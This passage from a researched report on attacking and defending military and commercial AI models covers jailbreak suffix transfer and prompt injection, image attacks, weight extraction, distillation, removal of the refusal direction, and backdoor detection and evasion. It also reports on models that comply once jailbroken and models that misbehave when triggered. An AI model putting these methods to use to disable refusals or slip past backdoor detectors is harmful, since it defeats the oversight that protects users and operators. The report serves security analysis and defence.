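Laboratory results may overstate what a patch can do by itself, but studying the model alone can also understate the danger, because an enemy could combine methods. For instance, it could steal the weights through ordinary hacking and then use them to design a patch. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complained that work on these risks had been "overly focused on the model". He acknowledged in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that defenders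 had not fully explored such combinations.

SABER is meant to replace these guesses with measurements. Its red team tries to slow down the ground vehicle and make the drone's missions fail under conditions as close as possible to real military use. DARPA told bidders that the team would have to consider effects on several sensors and that the exercises would test all four levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to none. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for part of the work. No results seem to have become public by early December, so there are none yet that could contradict DARPA's statement that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings.

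### Do crafted patterns beat paint and decoys?

The closest thing to a battlefield trial comes from Ukraine, where Russian forces have painted military vehicles in bold patterns resembling the "dazzle" camouflage that navies used in the First World War (Chapple, *Zebra Trucks*). In *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from the Radionavigation Lab at the University of Texas at Austin, the lab's Todd Humphreys says this can work because the trucks no longer look like the pictures used to train the drones' vision model. He expects any one design to work only briefly, because the Ukrainians can retrain the model on pictures of striped trucks. The Russians can then change the stripes.

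Nobody has published figures on how many trucks the stripes have saved. The Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes that remote operators still fly the drones, and an operator can recognise a truck with stripes on it. The case shows an army attacking machine vision in the field, but it doesn't show that the attack works or that the Russians took their patterns from research papers. They could have found the patterns by trial and error.

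Woo and Lee's digital tests allow a more direct comparison between crafted and crude methods. The detector's mean average precision was 56% on ordinary pictures, 20% with a random pattern on the car's roof, and 6% with a crafted one. Most of the drop therefore came from simply covering part of the car. The crafted pattern had a clearer advantage in lowering the detector's confidence, which it cut by 73%, compared with 29% for the random pattern. The outdoor results include no random poster, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect there came from the design.

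In RAND's comparison, which used intercepted speech instead of pictures, crude methods worked better than a sophisticated attack from the research literature. A model identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82% of the time. The sophisticated attack, which added carefully computed noise, reduced this to 70%. Ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and slightly lowering the recording's sampling rate, which people could not hear, reduced it to 32%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the sophisticated attack, because its inventors had designed it to fool transcription software, not speaker recognition. But the crude methods needed no knowledge of the model.

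A good decoy, such as a dummy tank, can also fool both people and models, and its builder does not need to know which model the enemy uses. If it gives off heat and reflects radar like a tank, it can fool several sensors at once. But people tend to notice crafted patterns. *VFACamou* (2026) gives this as one reason earlier designs are hard to use, and describes wearable camouflage against reconnaissance drones, designed to deceive both people and detectors.

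Bastian's slides list both camouflage and decoys as examples of attacks on an infrared target-recognition system. This makes sense for an army, which wants the enemy to miss its vehicles whether or not the method came from a machine-learning paper.

The research can help an attacker design a pattern that has more effect than a random one of the same size, which matters when an army can't cover the whole vehicle. An attacker may also be able to choose which mistake the model makes. Zhang and colleagues mention a 3D-printed turtle that a model classified as a rifle. Making a tank look like a bus could be more useful than only keeping the model from recognizing it. The outdoor vehicle tests did not demonstrate control over the mistake. When Di and colleagues' camouflage worked, the detectors sometimes missed the car and sometimes called it a vase or a suitcase.

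These advantages would matter most against a drone that has lost its radio link and has to finish an attack using one camera, with no human checking. They matter much less when an analyst will review the image or when radar can find the vehicle anyway.

Crafted patterns may also take longer to discover than decoys. A decoy that fools a model produces a false detection, which the defender can use as a training example once somebody recognises it. When a pattern hides a vehicle, there is no detection to review, so the defender may not know that the model needs retraining. Once the defender retrains it, the attacker needs a new pattern. Published methods can generate one on a computer without repeated field trials, but the attacker must have the updated model or a similar one.

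## What can an attacker do without the model's weights?

Armies keep the weights of their recognition models secret, and companies such as OpenAI and Google do the same with their best language models. An attacker can try to get around this by practising on a similar model, by querying the real one many times, or by using its answers to build a copy.

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | What stops it |
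|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | One or more similar models, and computing time | An altered input that may also fool the target | A target that differs too much from the substitutes |
| Repeated queries | Many slightly different inputs sent to the target | An input that the attacker has seen work | No access, limits on queries, or answers that reveal little |
| Copying | Thousands to millions of questions sent to the target | A model that behaves like the target, or a few of its weights | The same obstacles, and answers that the operator has altered |

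Only the attack that uses a substitute model requires no contact with the target. That matters in war because a classified system may accept no queries from outsiders. DARPA told bidders for SABER's red team that it might give them a stand-in for the systems they would attack, but that they should be prepared to use their own.

### Practising on a substitute

Attacks can transfer because models that learn similar tasks from similar data often come to rely on the same features. The best-known demonstration on language models is now three years old. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, looked for suffixes, strings of mostly meaningless text that a user adds to a forbidden request. They worked on the open-weight models Vicuna and Guanaco, whose weights showed them which changes to a suffix would make the model more likely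 to begin its answer by agreeing. They then tried the suffixes on closed models with 388 harmful requests:

| Target | Request alone | One suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

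The last column describes an attacker who can read each answer and try again. An enemy who plants one text in a document and never sees the result would be closer to the case in the second-to-last column.

These jailbreaks are examples of misuse rather than subversion, but they show what affects how well an attack transfers between models. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may be why the suffixes worked better on the GPT models. When Zou and colleagues used a Llama model trained on Claude's answers as the substitute, the suffixes transferred better on average than those from any other substitute they compared. Success against other models rose during the first half of the search for a suffix and then began to fall, apparently because the suffix was becoming fitted to quirks of the models used to build it.

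Suffixes transfer much less well to newer models. The improved method in *TAO-Attack* (2026) succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models, and all four models are old. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted Zou and colleagues' method to prompt injection and tested it in AgentDojo's simulated offices and banks. Text they built on a small Qwen model worked about 25% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

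With pictures, however, an attacker can often fool commercial models without their weights. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences altered photographs slightly so that a model would describe a different scene of the attacker's choice. They designed the pictures using three open versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, and sent no queries to the target models while doing so. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average against ten leading commercial models, with rates of 77.2% against GPT-5.4 and 80.9% against Gemini 3.1. An earlier method using the same CLIP models succeeded 36.2% of the time.

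Earlier attacks compared the altered photograph with the chosen scene only at the substitute model's last layer. Nie and colleagues found that different models can resemble each other more in the layers just before it, so they made the comparison at several late layers and favoured changes that worked about equally well on all three substitutes. Six commercial models described a market scene when shown the same altered photograph. Having the models reason for longer was not a reliable defence and sometimes made the attack more effective.

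Attacks that use pictures probably transfer better than attacks that use text partly because an attacker can adjust a pixel by a tiny amount but has to change text a word or a fragment at a time. Many models may also process pictures in similar ways. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) reports that an attack worked 82% of the time on a version of CLIP and 39% to 52% on three other picture-reading components, so the attack depended partly on features specific to CLIP.

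Such photographs are a more serious threat than the suffixes to an intelligence service whose assistant reads pictures from the web. A foreign navy could post a picture of tankers in its port that the assistant misidentifies as a market. But websites often shrink and compress photographs, which might weaken the attack. An army that wants to fool a drone cannot alter the pixels, so it has to deal with distance, glare and the other physical limits on patches.

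### Searching by repeated queries

An attacker who can query the target doesn't have to guess whether an attack will transfer. If a recognition model outputs a confidence score, the attacker can change the picture slightly, see whether the score falls, and keep the changes that help. Some methods need only the label. They can start with a picture the model already misclassifies and move it step by step towards the picture the attacker wants to use, checking at each step that the model still misclassifies it.

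Working out an attack from the model's answers alone takes many queries. For a picture of 10,000 pixels, an attacker with the weights can work out in one calculation which way to change every pixel. Without the weights, testing the pixels one at a time would take about 10,000 queries for each step of the attack. Better methods change many pixels together, but an attack may still need hundreds or thousands of queries.

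An attacker can use one language model to search for attacks on another. Hofer and colleagues had one model write a planted instruction and another grade the target's reaction from 1 to 10. The attacking model then used the grade and the target's full reply to improve the instruction. This method succeeded 45.2% of the time against the small Qwen model, while the suffix method, which used the weights, succeeded only 24.1% of the time. Hofer and colleagues say the suffix method did poorly because its search was unstable with the computing time they allowed it. Against GPT-5, searching by queries worked about 5% of the time, which is low but much better than transferring text from Qwen.

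Companies already face such searches. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. Most failed. The lab then ran a much larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

A company can limit queries, hide confidence scores and ban suspicious accounts, but it has to keep serving customers. An army can refuse outsiders any access. An attacker would then need a spy, a stolen password or real vehicles in front of the sensor to get any answer from the system, and methods that search for an attack by querying the model need a great many answers.

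However, the Pentagon's language models are also commercial products. A Chinese officer who cannot reach Gemini on GenAI.mil may still be able to reach the public version, perhaps through a reseller. The officer could try attacks on the public version until one worked, then hope that it transferred to the military version. The military version may have different instructions and filters, or may be an older release, but the public version is probably a much closer substitute than any open-weight model. An army that trains its own model from scratch doesn't give its enemies a public version to test attacks on.

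It can also be hard to know which model to practise on. Anthropic found that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. One of those customers worked with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry. Anyone planning to attack that customer's assistant would presumably have practised on DeepSeek's model, which was the wrong one.

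### Copying a model through its answers

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a copy's accuracy and its fidelity. An accurate copy does a task as well as the original, while a faithful copy gives the same answer to every input, including the ones the original gets wrong. A competitor may be satisfied with accuracy, but an attacker needs fidelity, at least in the mistakes. A copy that recognises tanks as well as the original but fails on different pictures is poorly suited to practising attacks.

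Carlini and colleagues recovered actual weights from models that OpenAI was selling at the time. They took advantage of the way a language model chooses its next word. The model first reduces the text to a list of internal numbers, h of them. Its last layer, a table of weights W, then turns this list into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary:

scores = W × internal numbers

The vocabulary is much larger than h (one version of Meta's Llama has 32,000 entries and 4,096 internal numbers), so the scores cannot vary freely. Once an attacker has collected h sufficiently different lists of scores, every further list is a combination of the earlier ones. In a test on an open model with 2,048 internal numbers, new queries stopped adding information after the first 2,048. An attacker can find h by counting queries up to that point, and can recover W from the collected scores, except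 for an unknown mixing of its columns.

OpenAI let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen words and see the probabilities of the few most likely words, which was enough to reconstruct the scores it did not show. Recovering the last layer cost $4 for a small model called ada and $12 for a larger one, babbage. Finding h for two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting the whole last layer of those two models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but they did not do it, to protect the weights. OpenAI had approved the experiments in advance and confirmed the results.

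OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive. Another team had found the same flaw independently, and Carlini and colleagues argue that malicious actors would probably have found it too. Carlini's team saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer, nor any immediate practical use for that layer. The attack did steal weights through queries, but it fell far short of giving an attacker white-box access.

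Copying behaviour is less exact and has happened on a far larger scale. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Developers often do this with their own models. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

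The numbers have since grown. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. It attributed over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months and over 12 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations in a joint advisory. They named six companies, said the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, and listed versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models copied. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times, quotes an expert who calls distillation a widely used technique and the charges an attempt to hold China back. The expert used to head a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese company that Anthropic later accused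 as well. Anthropic agrees that distillation itself is legitimate, but objects to the fake accounts, the stolen payment details and the breach of its terms.

The companies apparently wanted better products, not practice targets. But the campaigns may have produced good substitutes for American models, since Zou and colleagues' attacks transferred best from a model trained on Claude's answers. Attacks transferred poorly from Qwen in Hofer and colleagues' tests, but those tests used Qwen 3, and Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers it collected from Claude for versions 3.5 to 3.7. Someone would have to repeat the test on those versions to find out whether they are good substitutes.

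Defenders can reduce what an attacker gains by copying a model. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training another model than the full text. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers sent to accounts that a company suspects of distillation. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills because its safeguards interfered, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. These measures are not relevant to a classified recognition model, because an enemy cannot query it.

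### How a rival may get the weights after all

The easiest way to get a military model's weights is to download the model it was built on. *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the American intelligence company Recorded Future, concludes that China's armed forces and defence industry have very likely adapted foreign and domestic language models for intelligence work. In 2024, researchers from the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities described a system they had built on Meta's open-weight Llama 13B to analyse public sources. A Chinese defence contractor claims to have supplied the military with a similar tool based on one of DeepSeek's open-weight models.

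These examples do not show how much the Chinese military relies on such tools. The researchers who used Llama wrote that current language models make up too much to be used directly in this work. Recorded Future warns that contractors have reason to exaggerate what their products can do.

The United States has done the same. In November 2024, the contractor Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 adapted for American military and intelligence users. But the main models on GenAI.mil are closed, so an attacker can't download their weights.

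A military developer normally trains an open-weight model further on its own data, so an enemy who downloads the original does not have quite the same model. But attacks designed on the original may still work on the military's version. Text that Zou and colleagues designed for one Vicuna model nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models, and Hofer and colleagues' attacks worked far better within the Qwen family than outside it. An operator who wants to keep the model secret should therefore also hide which public model it came from.

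Attackers can also steal weights. The closest public case involves a Russian-speaking espionage group that Anthropic connects with Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group broke into companies that make drones and drone parts and stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system. It spent several days taking the system apart and identified its design, parts list and suppliers. Anthropic does not mention weights among the stolen material, but knowing the design would help an attacker build a better substitute.

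Capture is more of a problem for drones than for language models, which usually run in data centres. DARPA told bidders to assume that a drone carries its own graphics processor and a small recognition model. A drone that has to find targets while its radio link is jammed must carry its weights, so whoever recovers a crashed one may get them. The owner can encrypt the weights or design the hardware to erase them. Even then, the captor may be able to switch the drone on in a workshop, show it thousands of pictures and see what it reports, something the enemy could not do before capturing it.

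An attacker who has the weights can practise attacks without anyone counting their queries or closing their accounts. They can also study the model's internal signals or try to steer them. This advantage shrinks when the owner retrains the model, but the old version may still be a good substitute for the new one.

### How the chances combine

Suppose an army wants to fool a drone's recognition model that it has never seen. It guesses that there is a 0.6 chance that its substitute is close enough to the real model, a 0.4 chance that the attack transfers if so, and a 0.5 chance that its soldiers can deliver the attack. These are invented numbers, but they show how quickly the overall chance falls:

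0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12

Each step has a reasonable chance of success, yet the whole attack works only about one time in eight.

The calculation is easy to get wrong because closeness and transfer are not independent. If the army got its figure of 0.4 by testing on a mixture of close and distant models, that figure already allows for bad substitutes. Multiplying by 0.6 would then count the same problem twice, and the correct answer would be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The attacker can also improve both chances together by using several substitutes. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, an attack on GPT-4o succeeded 13% or 16% of the time when built with one substitute, depending on which was used, and 41% of the time when built with both. Adding more substitutes raised this only to 45%.

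Delivery can also depend on the other steps. A large, bold pattern might transfer to more models but be harder to fit on a vehicle. But a spy at the drone's manufacturer might be able to both identify the model and tamper with its data, so an army that managed one of these steps would be more likely to manage the other.

The connection matters most when an enemy attacks many drones. If ten attacks were independent and each had a 12% chance of working, the enemy would have a 72% chance of fooling at least one drone. But ten drones of the same type probably run the same model, so a substitute that is wrong for one is wrong for all of them. If only delivery varies from drone to drone, the chance of fooling at least one is about 24%, but when the attack works, it fools about five of the ten. The average is 1.2 drones either way, but a commander could plan for occasionally losing one drone much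 more easily than for losing half of them at once.

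## Can interpretability and steering be turned against a rival's model?

A language model processes text in layers. For every word or part of a word, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers have found that some kinds of behaviour, such as refusing a request, are accompanied by a particular pattern in the activations. Anyone who can change the activations while the model runs can strengthen or weaken the behaviour without changing the prompt. An enemy might find that very useful, but the activations normally stay on the operator's computers.

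### Finding a direction and using it

Call the list h. (In the theft of a model's last layer described earlier, h was the length of such a list. Here it is the list itself.) To find the pattern for refusal, researchers run the model on harmful requests, which it refuses, and on harmless ones, which it answers. They record h at the same layer and position each time, average each set, and subtract:

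direction = average h on harmful requests − average h on harmless requests

Whatever the two sets share, such as being written in English, mostly cancels out. Suppose the list has only three numbers and the averages are (5, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 2). The difference is (4, 0, 0). Dividing it by its length, 4, gives v = (1, 0, 0), a direction of length one.

Activation steering adds some multiple of v to the list:

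h + a·v

If h = (2, 1, 0) and a = 3, the result is (5, 1, 0). Increasing a pushes harder towards refusal, and a negative value pushes away from it.

To remove the direction completely, researchers subtract however much of it h contains:

h − (h·v)v

Here h·v means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, which gives 2×1 + 1×0 + 0×0 = 2. The removal is then

(2, 1, 0) − 2 × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 0)

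The formula works only if v has length one. If v were (2, 0, 0), h·v would be 4, and the subtraction would overshoot to (−6, 1, 0).

In a real model, the list has thousands of numbers and the direction is spread over many of them, but the arithmetic is the same. The removal changes only the part along v, which helps explain why it can switch off one behaviour with little damage to others.

### The refusal direction

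Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied this method to 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They computed candidate directions at every layer from the average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then kept the one that worked best on a separate set. When they removed this direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

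The researchers also made the removal permanent by editing the weights so that no layer could produce a signal along v. For a model with 70 billion parameters, this took less than $5 of computing. The next table shows how often six models then complied with 159 harmful requests. Standing instructions are text that a developer places before every conversation.

| Model | Unedited | Edited, with standing instructions | Edited, without them |
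|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Someone who wants forbidden help from a downloaded model can delete the standing instructions, so the last column applies to misuse. If an enemy tampered with a model that someone else was going to run, the operator's instructions would still be there, and the edit would have much less effect on the Llama models.

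Later work has corrected the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found families of directions, spanning up to five dimensions, that all control it. According to *Minionese* (2026), other researchers showed in 2025 that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays on, so a defender can look for the harmfulness signal.

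In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were dangerous, too vague, or beyond the model's abilities. Many of these directions differed considerably, and a few were nearly at right angles. But adding any of them had much the same effect of making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed how the refusal was worded. Removing the safety direction was more selective, and the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

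The basic method remains in use despite these corrections. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) applies the same subtraction, addition and removal to two newer 8-billion-parameter models.

Most of this research concerns misuse. A rival that removes the refusals from its own copy of Llama gets a more compliant assistant but doesn't change anyone else's copy. Arditi and colleagues argued that even this added little risk, because people could already undo a model's safety training by training it further. Making a model refuse more requests is closer to subversion, since it could stop an analyst's assistant from working, but refusals are easy to notice.

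### Why an ordinary user cannot steer a model

Steering requires read and write access to the model's internals. To find the direction, the attacker has to read the hidden state h while the model processes chosen prompts. To use it, the attacker has to change h before the next layer runs, or edit the weights to the same effect. An ordinary query interface only accepts and returns text, so its users can do neither.

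Some interfaces have offered limited write access. The feature that Carlini and colleagues exploited let customers adjust the scores of chosen words, but it acted after the last layer had finished and affected only the customer's own queries. Even if an interface let customers steer the model freely, a foreign officer could not use it to change the answers an American analyst receives. The officer would need access to the analyst's session or to the weights of the model the analyst uses.

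The model computes h from the prompt, so an attacker who cannot write to h directly can still look for words that push it in the desired direction. An open-weight relative of the target might help the attacker find them.

### Designing inputs with an open relative

Arditi and colleagues studied how a jailbreak suffix like those of Zou and colleagues affected the internal workings of a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. The suffix cut the refusal signal to about the level of a harmless request, whereas a random suffix of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that normally attended to the harmful instruction had shifted to the suffix. They tested only one suffix on this one small model, so the result suggested an explanation but didn't establish a general rule.

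Ball, Hasrati and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025). They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open-weight models and measured how far each suffix pushed the model's internal signals away from refusal. In all four models, suffixes that pushed further were more likely to work on requests they had not been designed for. The same was true when suffixes built on a Llama model were tried on a Qwen model. Suffixes built on the Qwen model showed no clear link when tried on the Llama model, probably because too few attacks succeeded to show one.

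Ball and colleagues then used this knowledge to build attacks by making the search favour suffixes with a strong push. On the Llama model, success rose from 552 to 855 of 40,000 combinations of suffix and request, or from 1.4% to 2.1%. This is a large relative gain on a very low rate, and it comes from the best of six settings. The strongest settings did worse than the ordinary search. Favouring a different kind of shift in the signals raised success from 29 to 53 of 2,000 combinations. They made these comparisons on a single model with 1 billion parameters and did not test a closed one.

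The ordinary search for attacks already uses the model's weights and doesn't require a theory of how refusal works. Interpretability helps an attacker only if it improves on that search, and for text the measured improvement is small.

The case is stronger for pictures. Nie and colleagues' altered photographs fooled commercial models about twice as often as photographs altered by an earlier method. Comparing signals at several late layers was only one of their changes, so knowledge of the layers may not account for the whole improvement. Still, this is the clearest case in which studying the inside of open models has helped with attacking closed ones using only inputs.

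### Tampering with the model itself

Stealing a model's weights does not alter the owner's copy, so a thief who wants to subvert it has to get a changed version installed, for instance through a supplier or a software update. With an open-weight model, an attacker can skip the theft, publish an altered version, and hope that a military contractor downloads it.

The permanent edit that Arditi and colleagues described would be easy to miss in ordinary performance tests. The edited Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% for the original. But a test of refusals would expose the edit because it is always active, so an attacker would probably prefer a backdoor, which can stay inactive until triggered. An operator who uses an unmodified public model can also detect changes to the weights by comparing the model's digital fingerprint with the developer's. This check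 doesn't work when a contractor has legitimately trained the model further, because that also changes the fingerprint.

Interpretability tools can themselves give an attacker a way to alter a model. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that breaks h into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then rebuilds h from them. If the operator feeds the rebuilt h back into the model, anyone who has tampered with the autoencoder can change the model's signals. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines an attacker who can change only one autoencoder at one layer, and not the language model itself. An operator therefore needs to check the origin of such tools as carefully as that of the model.

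An intruder inside the system that runs the model could steer it directly. Earlier studies listed by Arditi and colleagues found directions for topics, sentiment and truth as well as refusal, so in principle the intruder could change something less obvious than whether the model refuses. The intruder could also steer the model only for certain users or on certain days. Under DARPA's definition, this would count as an attack on the AI.

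An intruder with enough access to steer a rival's model could also rewrite the documents before the model reads them, change its answers, or copy the files. The main advantage of steering would be that the logs would still show the real prompt and the model's actual answer. The attacker would have to find suitable directions in that particular model's activations and keep the answers plausible. Published research could help with both tasks, but not with gaining access.

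### What the operator can see

All of this supports an argument that interpretability favours the defender. Whoever runs a model has its weights and can read its internal signals on every query, while an enemy usually has access only to a related model. The operator can also use steering. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for university researchers, lists steering as a possible way to correct an agent while it is running.

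The argument doesn't fully hold when an army uses a commercial model. Google, not the Pentagon, holds Gemini's weights, so the Pentagon has to either rely on Google to examine the model's internals or negotiate access. If an army uses an open-weight model, it has the weights, but anyone else, including a rival, can get them too.

The simplest way to use this access is a probe, a small program that multiplies h by a set of learned weights and adds up the results, much like h·v above. If the total is high, the probe raises an alarm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes scored above 99% at detecting when models with planted backdoors were about to misbehave. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random bad case above a random normal one, so guessing would give 50%. Some of these probes had not been trained on the hidden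 trigger.

The most extensive government evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives an average score of 93.5% for probes on language models with backdoors. The average was 99.8% for backdoors trained to respond immediately after the trigger, and 86.5% for those whose response could come anywhere later in the text. These figures use the best layer for each backdoor, and an operator facing an unknown backdoor might not be able to pick that layer.

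A probe with a high score can still raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. In a hypothetical set of one million documents, 100 contain a trigger. A probe that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would find 95 real cases and raise 9,999 false alarms. An intelligence service that reads millions of documents would need a much lower false-alarm rate, or a quick second check on flagged documents.

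These probes test for backdoors. Prompt injection, such as a hidden instruction in a news article, works without a backdoor, so good results on backdoors do not show that the probes would catch it.

An operator who can detect a trigger with a probe also does not necessarily know how to stop the behaviour it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when they met a trigger. Some of the features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly had no control over the switch, but removing certain others suppressed it.

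### Scanning for backdoors

An operator would rather find a backdoor before using the model, when the trigger is still unknown. TrojAI's teams mostly tried two approaches. The first was to search the weights for statistical oddities, which was fast but worked less well as models grew. The second was to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour, which took more computing but was arguably more successful.

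In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean models from backdoored ones perfectly. Every trigger in that test worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst result was roughly as good as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering the detectors lost very little performance. But a trigger that works half the time may be enough for an enemy who can show it to a system many times.

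Reese and colleagues found that clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts that look like backdoors and set off false alarms. Detectors often overfit to the models they had been developed on. No method could yet remove a known backdoor with certainty and without harming the model. An operator with a suitable replacement may do better to discard the backdoored model.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a newer Microsoft scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It relies on models memorising some of their training data. A backdoored model often repeats the examples used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger, when given only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The scanner collects 510 such outputs and picks out recurring strings. It then tests whether any of these strings makes the model's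 answers unusually predictable and different from normal, and whether the model processes the string largely separately from the rest of the prompt.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed phrase, and missed the other five because it failed to isolate the trigger or ranked it too low. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of 13.

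The Microsoft team had planted 45 of the 47 backdoors itself, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters. When the team ran two competing detectors on its models, the detectors did worse than their inventors had reported, and Microsoft's own scanner may also do worse on other people's backdoors. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs the model's files and cannot check a model available only through a query interface. An army using a Google or OpenAI model through such an interface would have to ask the company to run the scanner.

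Triggers based on meaning are harder to find than fixed strings. For example, a model might misbehave whenever a document discusses a particular port, whatever the wording. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal signals when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, had more success with a less exact method. They train a presumably clean model to reproduce the suspect model's signals on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one, so the two models differ most on prompts near the trigger. One of their test models quoted the villain Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. When prompts were ranked by how much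 the two models differed, those about Harry Potter rose towards the top. A person still has to read the list and work out what it means. The method did noticeably better than chance on every backdoor they tested, but much better on some than on others.

### Can attackers evade a published detector?

A rival can also read these papers and test a backdoor against a published detector before releasing the model. The TrojAI results suggest that an attacker could evade detection by accepting a less reliable trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that many backdoors respond to fragments of their trigger, which makes them easier for a scanner to find, and that an attacker could train the backdoor to respond only to the exact string.

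Haselhorst and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker who knew how it worked. The attacker trained the backdoored model to keep its internal signals close to those of a clean one, but could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. This is better evidence than a test against an attacker unaware of the detector, but the inventors of a defence seldom try as hard to break it as others do. Tailored attacks got past the defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and they may also get past backdoor detectors.

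The attacker in that test did not know which ordinary prompts the defender would use. An operator can keep such details secret even when the method is public. IARPA similarly withheld the models it used for testing in TrojAI, while publishing others for researchers to practise on. An operator can also run several detectors, so an attacker has to evade all of them. TrojAI's evaluators found that combinations of detectors from different teams did better than combinations from one team, although the gains did not always carry over to new data.

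Time also helps the defender somewhat. Once the operator has the model, the attacker usually cannot change the backdoor, while the operator can scan again whenever researchers publish a better method. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), three simulated attackers pushed the traces of their triggers deeper into the model. One version of the detector recovered 8 of 12 triggers, and an improved version recovered all 12. An operator who had kept the model's files could run the improved version on them, though the enemy might already have used the backdoor by then.

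## Can states shape what language models learn by poisoning training data?

An attacker can put a backdoor into a language model without tampering with its weights. Developers train these models on text copied from the public web, where a foreign government can publish as easily as anyone else. A state that plants pages there might change what a rival's model learns in training. Or it might change only what the model reads when answering a question, which is easier to do and to reverse.

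### Learning a page and looking it up

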